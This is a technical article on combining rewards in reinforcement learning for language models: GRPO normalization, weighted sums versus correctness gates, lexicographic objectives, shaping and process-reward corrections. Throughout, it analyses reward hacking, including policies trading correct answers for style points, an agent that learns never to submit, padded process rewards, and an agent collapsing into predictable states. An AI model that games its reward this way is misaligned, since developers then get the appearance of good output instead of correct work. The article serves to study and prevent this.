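# Gated rewards: making format and style points depend on valid, correct output

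## The signals that are combined and how training uses them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming problems with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually also want output that other software can read, and people prefer it short, tidy and well explained, so many training recipes add a reward for some of these qualities. The simplest way to combine the rewards is to add them up, whereas a gated reward gives credit for the added qualities only when the output meets a more important condition, such as having the right answer.

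*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name RLVR. Its reward is a fixed amount if a deterministic function finds the answer correct, and zero otherwise. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call those judgments subjective and consider a match with a known answer or a passed test suite the stronger training signal where one exists.

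### From several attempts to one update

Take the problem "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20?", whose answer is 210. One round of training on it goes roughly like this:

1. The policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, writes a group of outputs. It picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly by chance, so the outputs differ.
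2. A parser, a small program, looks in each output for the final answer, say a number inside a box. If it finds none, the output is invalid.
3. A verifier compares the number with 210. For a programming problem it would run the code against tests.
4. A reward function turns these results into one number per output.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the better-scored outputs become more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely.

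The last step needs a rule for what counts as "better". *DeepSeekMath* (2024) supplied one that many developers now use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that model and takes the average reward of the group as its yardstick. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

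$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage means that the output scored above its group's average, and the update then pushes up the probability of its tokens. A negative advantage pushes them down. When the reward comes only at the end of the output, every token gets the same advantage, whether or not it had anything to do with the result. GRPO also limits how far a single update can profitably move the probabilities, and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

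Suppose the policy writes four outputs and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the variance is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625)/4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct output has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Papers differ on a detail here. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, divides the squared distances by G, as above, so that two outputs with unequal rewards always get +1 and −1. The worked examples of Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give ±0.7071 for the same case, which is what comes out after division by G−1. In the calculation with four outputs that convention would yield +1.5 and −0.5. It rescales the whole group by one factor and leaves the order alone. (What the division does to the weights of several combined rewards is a separate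 and less innocent matter.)

The advantage depends only on how an output's reward compares with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as the reason for sampling many outputs per prompt. A reward of 0.6 produces a positive advantage in a group that averages 0.4 and a negative one in a group that averages 0.8. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the task from that group. When correctness is the only reward, this happens whenever the policy gets every attempt at a problem right or every attempt wrong. An extra reward for layout or brevity breaks such ties, but the resulting update then depends only on layout or brevity.

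### What developers reward

Correctness is the main reward in the recipes relevant here, and any other reward is auxiliary. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise distinguishes primary from auxiliary rewards. The table shows an example of each common component in math and in code.

| Component | In math | In code | Cost to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | The parser finds a number in a box | The parser finds one marked code block | Low |
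| Correctness | The number equals the reference answer | The program passes the tests | High |
| Format | The reasoning stands between its tags, before the answer | The plan comes first and the code last | Low |
| Length | The solution stays under 1,000 tokens | The program stays under 60 lines | Usually low |
| Style | Each equation has its own line | Variable names follow one convention | Low |
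| Explanation | Each step gives its reason | Comments say why the algorithm works | Middling |

The parse and format rewards are easy to earn because the same few tokens satisfy them on every problem. Once the policy has learned to open and close the right tags, it collects these rewards even on problems it cannot solve. The two components overlap, but an output can break the required layout and still contain an answer that a lenient parser would find.

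An output can meet a length limit simply by stopping, but on hard problems this can cut off reasoning that the answer needs. Some recipes therefore replace the strict limit with a sliding penalty. In the version Roitman describes, an output loses nothing up to a safe length, and beyond that the penalty rises in proportion to the extra length, reaching its full value at the maximum. With a safe length of 800 tokens and a maximum of 1,000, an output of 900 tokens loses half the penalty.

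The quality of an explanation is harder to score, because a program can't simply look up whether an argument is clear. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists two relevant ways to score reasoning. One checks individual steps, for example whether an inference follows a valid rule. The other uses a model trained on human or AI feedback to rate the reasoning as a whole. Rewards for the quality of the steps rather than the final answer are called process rewards. *DeepSeekMath* tried them with GRPO. A model scored each step, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores of all the steps that ended at or after it. A good process reward might be nearly as hard to earn as correctness, but a weak one rewards prose that only resembles good reasoning, which is much easier to write.

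The correctness reward is harder to earn than the others because the policy has to solve the problem. It is also often binary, which the survey notes is simple but gives sparse feedback. Liu and colleagues warn that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights the developer chose. The components can also have different scales. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use task, the format reward is 0 or 1, while the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3.

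Many later recipes start from the two-part reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. The accuracy reward "evaluates whether the response is correct". For math problems with a definite result, the model must give its final answer in a specified format, such as a box, so that a rule can check it. For programming problems from the site LeetCode, a compiler can produce feedback from predefined test cases. The format reward requires the model to put its thinking between a pair of tags. The prompt template also asks for the answer in its own tags, but the description of the format reward mentions only the thinking. The paper doesn't give weights for the two rewards.

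Even this small recipe depends on parsing. The accuracy reward checks the answer in the box, so a correct answer elsewhere may earn no accuracy reward. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over training. DeepSeek used rules instead of neural reward models because it had found that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better. The paper lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly for the same reason and partly because it is difficult to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is right.

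For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward closer to style, for language consistency, because R1-Zero tended to mix languages in its reasoning. This reward equals the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, and it is added to the accuracy reward. Comparison runs showed that it slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer readable reasoning. That choice is legitimate, but it trades some correctness for style, which is possible because the two rewards are summed.

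By 2026 the optional extra had become ordinary enough that *ReSyn* (2026), which trains reasoning models on automatically generated problems and verifiers, mentions it in a single sentence of its description of RLVR. Once there is more than one component, the developer has to choose a rule for combining them:

- A weighted sum multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results, whatever the other components are.
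- A parse gate gives an output no further reward unless the parser can find an answer in it.
- A correctness gate pays auxiliary rewards only on correct outputs.

Published rewards use all of these ingredients, sometimes in combination. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) applies a strict parse gate to models that answer questions by searching documents. It multiplies the answer reward by a format reward of 0 or 1, so an output with the wrong structure earns nothing. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) combines a gate with a sum. An output in a valid format earns a weighted sum of format and correctness, and an invalid one earns zero. Liu and colleagues give the general form of a gate, in which one reward counts only if another reaches a chosen threshold. The obvious alternative to a gate is to keep the sum and give the auxiliary reward a smaller weight.

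### Four outputs under a weighted sum

For the earlier problem, the sum from 1 to 20, the policy might write the four outputs below. The reward is 0.4c + 0.1p + 0.5s, where c is 1 if the verifier finds the output correct, p is 1 if the output parses, and s is a style score between 0 and 1.

| Output | What it contains | p | c | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One bare line, then 210 in the box | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
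| B | A clear derivation that ends with 210 in running text, no box | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C | Numbered steps in clean notation, then 200 in the box | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| D | A passable paragraph that ends with 190, no box | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Output B has the right answer, but its c is 0 because the verifier checks what the parser extracts, and the parser found nothing. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) follows the same convention for models that choose actions. A response without a valid tagged action earns no reward for its content and also receives a format penalty.

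Outputs like B can also come from a mismatched format check rather than a careless policy. Hugging Face's *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models* describes a check that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 could not pass. The software that wrapped their outputs kept only the text after the closing thinking tag, but the check required the thinking as well. The check also required answer tags that these models don't naturally produce. The example output fails even though it gives the correct boxed answer, 2, for 1 + 1.

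*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a model to recognize emotions, has the same proportions, so giving half the reward to style is less contrived than it may look. Its accuracy reward has a weight of 4 (40% of the total), two rewards for layout and the form of the reasoning have 0.5 each (10% together), and three rewards for citing hypotheses, consistent evidence and grounding in the input have 1, 2 and 2 (50% together). The weights came from a coarse search on validation data. The last group rewards something more substantial than polish, so only the proportions match. Still, the paper shows that a developer can give correctness less than half the weight without meaning to make it secondary.

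In the example, C earns 0.1 for parsing and 0.5 for style. A earns 0.4 for being correct, 0.1 for parsing and only 0.05 for style. The group's mean is 0.45 and its standard deviation is about 0.137, so the advantages are +1.10 for C, +0.73 for A, −0.37 for B and −1.46 for D. If correctness were the only reward, the advantages would be +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others, as in the earlier calculation.

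Every grader judged C correctly. The parser found a number in its box, the verifier rejected that number, and C's presentation is better than A's. But the sum still ranks this wrong answer first, and the update reinforces it more than the right one.

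## The arithmetic of sums and gates

Output C beat output A because it gained 0.45 in style and lost only 0.40 by being wrong. A larger weight on correctness would have prevented this, and a short calculation shows how large it must be.

### When a sum puts every correct output first

Let the reward be Kc + a, where K is the weight of correctness and a is everything the output earns from auxiliary rewards. Call the smallest auxiliary total that a correct output can have L, and the largest that a wrong output can have H. The worst correct output then earns K + L and the best wrong one earns H, so every correct output outranks every wrong one exactly when

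$$K > H - L$$

For every correct output to score higher than every wrong one, the correctness reward K must exceed H − L, where H is the highest auxiliary reward a wrong output can get and L is the lowest a correct output can get. In the example, L is 0.1, because a correct output always parses, and H is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. K would have to exceed 0.5, but it was 0.4. If an auxiliary reward has no upper limit, such as a bonus for each reasoning step, no value of K is large enough.

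The condition only compares correct outputs with wrong ones. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to repair software over at most 15 turns. The outcome is worth 10 if the patch passes the tests, 0 if it fails them, −1 if the agent submits without having changed anything, and −2 if it never submits. Each turn can earn another 0.4: 0.1 for a well-formed action, 0.1 if the tool call runs, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool. If these rewards are simply added, a failed run can reach 6 and a successful one gets at least 10, so the condition holds. But an agent that spends 15 turns on harmless commands and never submits can get −2 + 6 = 4, while one that submits a failing patch after five turns gets at most 2. On tasks that the agent hardly ever solves, training depends almost entirely on the ranking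 among failures, and this ranking favors never submitting, which is what the agent did when Sun and colleagues trained it on the plain sum.

### Why the right order is not enough

Even when a summed reward ranks every correct output above every incorrect one, it can favor the less accurate policy. Training raises the average reward over many problems, so a policy can lose some correct answers and make up the lost reward with format and style points on other problems.

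Suppose policy X solves 60% of the problems and always has a style score of 0, while policy Y solves 50% and always has a style score of 1. Under the reward c + ws, where w is now the weight of style, X averages 0.6 and Y averages 0.5 + w, so Y has the higher average when w exceeds 0.1. The order condition only requires w to be below 1. So for any w between 0.1 and 1, the sum ranks every correct output above every wrong one but gives the higher average to the policy that solves fewer problems.

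With style behind a correctness gate, the reward becomes c(1 + ws). X still averages 0.6, while Y averages 0.5(1 + w) and overtakes X once w exceeds 0.2. Y's accuracy is ten percentage points lower than X's, which reduces its correctness reward by 0.1 under either formula. But Y earns the style bonus on all its outputs under the sum and on only half of them under the gate.

If X solves a share x of the problems and Y solves a smaller share y, Y outscores X under the sum when w exceeds x − y, and under the gate when w exceeds (x − y)/y. In each row of the table, Y solves five problems for every six that X solves.

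| X solves | Y solves | Sum: Y wins once w exceeds | Gate: Y wins once w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.20 |

A sum prices accuracy in percentage points, whereas a gate prices it in proportion to what the policy already solves. On hard problems, where nearly all outputs are wrong, this makes a twentyfold difference to the weight a developer can afford. On easy ones it makes almost none, because there are few wrong outputs left from which to withhold the style reward. (All these figures concern the average of the raw reward, before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.)

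A threshold gate stops the policy from collecting the easy reward on its own, which is important, but the policy can still score higher by giving up some accuracy for that reward. With a weight of 1 on each reward, the rule from Liu and colleagues gives 1 + s for a correct output and nothing for a wrong one, so X averages 0.6 and Y averages 1.0. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the gate's effect when they write that it forces the model to maximize the prioritized reward first and will "completely alleviate" the problem of easy rewards taking over.

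### The forms of a gate

The next table shows the scores of the four outputs from the earlier example under several rules. As before, p stands for parsing, c for correctness and s for style. The bracket [c ≥ t] equals 1 if c reaches the threshold t, and 0 otherwise. In the smooth gate, q is a graded correctness score between 0 and 1, and g(q) rises gradually from 0 to 1 as q increases.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | D |
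|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.1p + 0.4c + 0.5s | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Parse gate | p(0.1 + 0.4c + 0.5s) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Tiers | 0 if unparsed; 0.1 if parsed but wrong; 0.5 if correct; 1 if correct and s ≥ 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Threshold gate | 0.4c + 0.5s[c ≥ t], with t = 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | cs | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth gate | 0.4q + 0.5s·g(q) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
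| Full order | p(0.1 + c(0.4 + 0.5s)) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

A parse gate alone removes the reward for B and D, but C, the polished wrong answer, still gets the highest reward. The gate only ensures that the verifier has something to check.

Tiers replace the arithmetic with a list of levels, each with a fixed reward. The software agent's outcome reward, with its values of −2, −1, 0 and 10, has this form. The developer can see from the list how the levels are ordered, but differences within a level don't affect the reward. A correct output with a style score of 0.49 gets the same reward as one with a score of 0.

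Liu and colleagues use the threshold gate. Sun and colleagues extend it to any number of rewards by giving each a priority and a threshold, so that a reward counts only if all rewards of higher priority have cleared their thresholds. Their text treats a score exactly at the threshold as cleared, but their equation does not. The difference matters because two of their thresholds equal scores that outputs can get. By their description, a failing patch, which scores 0 against an outcome threshold of 0, should open the gate, but a malformed action, which scores 0 against a format threshold of 0, should not. Neither reading fits both cases. Thresholds between the attainable scores, such as −0.5 for the outcome and 0.05 for the format, would avoid the problem.

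A bare product has a peculiarity of its own. Under cs, a correct output with no style at all earns nothing, the same as a wrong one, so each reward gates the other. Adding a base amount for correctness, as in c(1 + ws), repairs this. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use a product with such a base to train models that reason about images:

$$R = 0.10f + 0.25c + 0.75\,c\,m\,(1 + 0.15k)$$

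Here f is 1 if the output has the required structure, m is the share of reasoning steps whose results match a checked reference solution, and k is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. The format term is outside the gate, so a well-formed wrong answer still gets 0.10. A correct answer gets between 0.25 and 1.2125, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. But most of that range depends on m, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative derivation may receive only partial credit. A well-formed correct solution by an unusual route might get 0.35, less than a third of the reward for the expected route. The method raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points over the starting models, but it also includes supervised training on recycled outputs, so that figure doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

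Taking a minimum also prevents strong scores from making up for a weak one. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports work that traced the hacking of process rewards largely to summing them. Crediting each step with the minimum of the rewards still to come, instead of their sum, reduced the problem substantially. For example, steps scored 1, 1, −1 and 1 have a sum of 2 and a minimum of −1. Adding more steps that look good raises the sum but not the minimum.

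Smooth gates are useful when correctness comes in degrees, such as the share of tests passed or the F1 score that one logged training run uses. With a hard threshold, a single test can decide whether the whole style reward counts. But gradual opening weakens the order. Under q(1 + 0.5s), a stylish program that passes eight of ten tests earns 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, more than the 1.0 of a plain program that passes all ten. In general, the stylish program wins once q exceeds 1/(1 + w), here two-thirds. A steeper gate helps. With q + 0.5sqⁿ and ten tests, an exponent of 16 is the smallest whole number that keeps a stylish program with nine passes below a plain one with ten. At that point the gate is nearly a threshold again. (A hard threshold set below full marks has the same weakness, because it pays the full style reward to programs that still fail some tests.)

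The last rule in the table checks parsing first, then correctness, then style. An unparseable output scores 0, a parseable but wrong one scores 0.1, and a correct one scores between 0.5 and 1. The 0.1 is a parse floor, a small reward for readable output even when the answer is wrong. The advantages become +1.70 for A, −0.27 for C, and −0.71 for B and D. The weighted sum had given C the highest advantage. B now gets the same advantage as D, even though its derivation was sound and its answer was right.

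The reward could also be written as 0.1p + c(0.4 + 0.5s) without changing the scores, because c is already 0 whenever p is 0, as with output B. The p in front of the bracket matters if the verifier has another way to find the answer when p is 0, or if the developer later adds a term that doesn't depend on c.

This formula can also give the less accurate policy a higher average reward. If both policies always parse, X averages 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.34, and Y averages 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. Y's accuracy could fall to about 27% before X caught up. Under the original sum, Y would have stayed ahead without solving a single problem, so the gate helps a great deal, but the style weight is still much too high if the ten-point difference in accuracy matters. Changing the formula to 0.1 + c(0.8 + 0.1s) puts X ahead, with an average of 0.58 to Y's 0.55.

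### Penalties under a gate

So far the auxiliary term a has only added reward, but it can also be a penalty. Under c(1 + a), a correct output with a = −1.2 earns −0.2, while any wrong output earns 0. A program that passes every test but runs far over its length limit would then score below one that fails. Correct outputs score above wrong ones only if a stays above −1.

Milder penalties still leave correct outputs scoring above wrong ones, but they apply only to correct outputs, since a wrong output loses nothing however long or untidy it is. Suppose X is correct 60% of the time and Y 50%, and a correct output earns 1 before penalties. If all of X's outputs are too long, none of Y's are, and excess length lowers the reward by d, then X averages 0.6(1 − d) and Y averages 0.5, so Y overtakes X once d exceeds about 0.17. Training also doesn't push the policy to keep its failed attempts short,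 which matters if they take up most of the computing time.

The developer can instead subtract the penalty outside the gate, so that wrong outputs lose points as well as correct ones. But the penalty is then an ordinary term in a sum. Y overtakes X once d exceeds 0.1. If correctness is worth 1, the largest penalty has to stay below 1 to preserve the order.

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) combines a gated bonus for correct outputs with a format penalty on every output. Under its theorem on safe shaping, a correct output earns at least a positive base reward before its format penalty, and a wrong output earns zero or less. The paper concludes that correct outputs consistently receive the higher advantage, but this comparison omits the correct output's format penalty. With a base reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.2, a badly formatted correct output with no bonus totals −0.2, while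 a well-formatted wrong one totals 0. The conclusion holds if the largest penalty is smaller than the base reward, which is the same order condition that applies to sums.

### Lexicographic objectives

A correctness gate ranks outputs by correctness first and style second, but training averages the reward over outputs, so better style can still make up for Y's lower rate of correct outputs. A lexicographic objective ranks whole policies by how often they are correct and uses style only to break ties. It ranks X above Y however much style is worth, because X is correct 60% of the time and Y 50%.

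*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) brought such orderings into reinforcement learning with the story of Leibniz's ass. The ass stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, a thief may empty the other, and because it is unwilling to lose either, it stays put and starves. A sensible ass would first make sure it eats enough to survive, then choose the way of doing so that loses the fewest plates.

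Under a strict order, a second criterion matters only when policies tie on the first, and two policies almost never have exactly the same accuracy. A policy with 60.01% accuracy and terrible style beats one with 60.00% accuracy and perfect style. Gabor and colleagues therefore cap the first criterion at a critical value, beyond which further gains don't count. If accuracy counts only up to 50%, X and Y tie on accuracy, and Y wins on style. With the cut-off at 55%, X wins.

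The cut-off makes the problem harder to solve because reinforcement learning algorithms usually build up the value of a policy step by step, and a capped total doesn't break down neatly into steps. Gabor and colleagues use an approximation and note that it can lose optimal solutions. A quarter of a century later, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) still described the few existing approaches to lexicographic tasks as heuristics that lack theoretical guarantees and fail in practice, for example by not reaching the goal.

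That verdict seems too harsh on Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, who prove convergence for a version with a tolerance instead of a fixed cut-off. They keep every policy whose expected first reward lies within a chosen distance of the best attainable, then pick the best of those on the second reward, and so on. The developer doesn't have to know beforehand what level is attainable. In one family of their algorithms, training first maximizes accuracy and then improves style under the constraint that accuracy must not fall by more than the tolerance. For two objectives, the quantity to maximize is

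$$S + \lambda\,(C - k + \tau)$$

where S is average style, C is average accuracy, k is the accuracy reached before style came in, and τ is the tolerance. The multiplier λ rises whenever accuracy drops below k − τ. With k = 0.60 and τ = 0.02, X scores 0.02λ and Y scores 1 − 0.08λ, so X leads once λ exceeds 10. A weight of 10 on accuracy and 1 on style is the same as w = 0.1 in the plain sum, which was the threshold found earlier. So the method still uses a weighted sum, but it adjusts the weights during training until the constraint holds, and the developer states the acceptable loss in points of accuracy instead of guessing at w.

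The guarantees for Skalse and colleagues' algorithms that learn a value for each action require finitely many states and actions, endless trials of every action in every state, and a tolerance smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. They concede that one generally can't know this gap in advance, and no language model will try every continuation of every text even once. They also argue that there is generally no straightforward way to write a lexicographic task as a single reward that never favors a lesser objective, a difficulty that X and Y illustrate on a small scale.

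### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping addresses a different problem, which is that a reward at the end of a long task gives the learner little guidance along the way. Shaping adds rewards for progress, but these can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that receives −1 for every move and 100 for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, a move forward yields 2 and a move back yields −1, so the rider can gain 1 per round trip indefinitely without reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes an actual case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because it was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for moving away.

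Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found how to pay for progress safely. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is, and adds to each move from s to s′ the difference

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, let γ be 1 and let the potential rise by 3 with each position. A move forward gains 3, a move back loses 3, and the round trip again costs 2. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. As Müller and Kudenko (2025) put the result, it changes neither the optimal policy nor the ordering of policies by their returns.

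For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far. With γ = 1, the differences add up to Φ(finished output) − Φ(prompt), because the potentials in between cancel. The theorem requires the final potential to be 0, so every output for a prompt receives the same total, −Φ(prompt), and X still scores higher than Y however large the potentials are. If the developer instead gives the finished output a potential equal to its style score, that score stays in the total, and the result is an ordinary weighted sum.

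The same cancellation limits what shaping can do in GRPO. If the algorithm gives each output one reward at the end, shaping adds the same constant to every reward in the group, and the constant cancels out of the advantages. Shaping can only help an algorithm that credits individual steps, by crediting good steps sooner. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Müller and Kudenko add that its usefulness depends on those starting estimates and on the size of the original rewards, and that shifting the potential by a constant can make shaping more useful.

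Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy without further assumptions about the task. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, that proof relies on an assumption about how actions lead from state to state. A style bonus, gated or not, can be harmless in a particular task, but it lacks the general guarantee. Potential-based shaping has the guarantee because it never rewards style for its own sake, so it suits a developer who values good reasoning steps as a way to reach correct answers but is no use to one who also wants the solutions to read well.

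### Shaping applied to process rewards

Process rewards are a natural candidate for this treatment, since developers often add them only to make a sparse correctness reward easier to learn from. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, a three-page abstract at the AAMAS conference, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapt two methods derived from potential-based shaping. They state that both provably leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the abstract doesn't include the proofs.

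Their version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts from each step's process reward the average over the whole output:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

In this version, the corrected process rewards of an output always sum to zero, so without discounting its total reward is the correctness reward alone. Suppose four steps have process rewards of 1, 1, −1 and 1. Subtracting their average of 0.5 gives corrected rewards of 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. If each step is credited with the sum of the corrected rewards from that step onward, the credits are 0, −0.5, −1.0 and 0.5, and the bad third step gets the lowest. A long chain of plausible steps adds nothing to the total reward. However, if every step scores 1, every corrected reward is 0, so the process reward provides no guidance.

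The other method, ADOPS (Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping), intervenes only where the process reward would upset the order. Write U for the process reward that an output collects from a given step on, and U* for the most that an optimal policy would collect from there, with a floor of 0. The correction is

- min(0, 1 + U* − U − ε) for a wrong output, which caps its process reward a small amount ε below 1 + U*;
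- max(0, U* − U) for a correct output, which raises its process reward to at least U*.

A correct answer earns 1 by itself, so every correct output scores at least 1 + U* and every wrong one scores less than that. Like a gate, the correction depends on whether the answer is right, but a wrong output can keep some of its process reward.

Forbes and colleagues tested the corrections on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 worked answers to 5,750 questions, with each line of reasoning labeled 1 or −1. For each question, they looked for the answer with the highest total of correctness and process reward. The table gives shares of all answers. DELTA is an earlier correction by other researchers.

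| Reward | Correct, top total | Correct, below top | Wrong, top total | Wrong, below top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| DELTA | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Under the plain sum, only about one correct answer in seven had the top total for its question. A correct answer can miss the top total because another correct one has more lines labeled 1, so the 3.2% of answers that were wrong and still had the top total are clearer evidence of a problem. DELTA gave nearly all the correct answers the top total but let many more wrong ones tie for it.

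The zeros for GRM would appear on any dataset, because the process rewards of each answer sum to zero, leaving every correct answer with a total of 1 and every wrong one with 0. Forbes and colleagues rescored existing answers and did not train a model on the corrected rewards, so they showed that the incentive to pad is gone, but not that the redistributed credit helps a model learn.

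## How group normalization changes what a reward weight means

The order condition compares raw rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo the weights the developer chose.

Suppose the policy writes eight outputs for a hard problem and all of them are wrong. Four have the right layout and earn a format bonus of 0.1, while the other four earn nothing. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the well-formatted outputs get an advantage of 0.05/0.05 = +1 and the others get −1. In a group where four of eight outputs are correct and earn 1, with no format bonus, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The update therefore reinforces layout in the first group as strongly as correctness in the second. Lowering the bonus to 0.001 leaves these advantages unchanged, because it shrinks the numerator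 and the denominator by the same factor.

The weight works as intended only when correctness also varies within the group. In the next table, the reward is c + 0.1f, where f is 1 for a well-formatted output. Four of the eight outputs are well formatted. The last two columns show how much correctness and formatting each add to an output's advantage.

| Correct outputs | Standard deviation | Added by correctness | Added by format |
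|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.05 | – | 2.00 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.35 | 2.84 | 0.28 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 0.20 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.05 | – | 2.00 |

In a group of eight attempts, a single correct output cuts the influence of the format bonus to a seventh. But if the policy solves a problem only 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and at a 1% solve rate they all fail in 92%. On such problems, the format bonus is usually the only training signal.

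Roitman explains that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes advantages comparable across prompts with different reward ranges. But it also makes every group count equally. *TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening models' reasoning, points out that with binary rewards the squared advantages in a group always add up to the number of outputs, however many are correct. The same holds for any rewards that aren't all equal, so a group whose outputs differ only in layout has as much total influence as one whose outputs differ in correctness. *TRiMS* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. If that deviation were 0.4, the advantages in the all-wrong group would shrink to ±0.125, and halving the bonus would roughly halve them.

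A parse floor has the same effect as the format bonus. If all eight outputs are wrong and four parse, a floor of 0.1 again produces advantages of +1 and −1. This effect ends once every output parses, because the floor then adds the same amount to every reward.

A strict correctness gate gives every output in an all-wrong group a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts with such groups zero-variance prompts. The formula in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. Learning nothing from a failed group is better than learning only layout if the policy already knows the layout, and worse if it can't yet produce a parseable answer. In an all-correct group, every output passes the gate, and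 style gets its full ±1 whatever its weight. This is harmless by comparison because there is no wrong answer to reinforce.

### A small reward that took over training

Wang (2026) tested the cancellation directly in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and at most 0.1 per episode for predicting what they would observe next. The order condition was met, since the task reward was a hundred times the largest possible prediction reward.

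A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate still fell to about 1%, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward. Early in training, all four attempts at a task often failed, so small differences in prediction made up much of the variation in reward, and the division enlarged them. The policy drifted toward situations in which the next observation was easy to predict. It completed fewer tasks there, which produced more all-failed groups and strengthened the drift until the model predicted perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

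Wang then tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. Training collapsed each time, with final success rates of 0% or 1%, and the advantages stayed about as large. They reached 7 to 9 in either direction because the software normalized up to 200 individual steps together instead of four episodes. An agent trained without the division from the start reached 51.6%, but switching the division off after a collapse didn't restore any success. A control with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward didn't help even without the division. Keeping the division but dropping all-failed groups from the update gave 39.6%.

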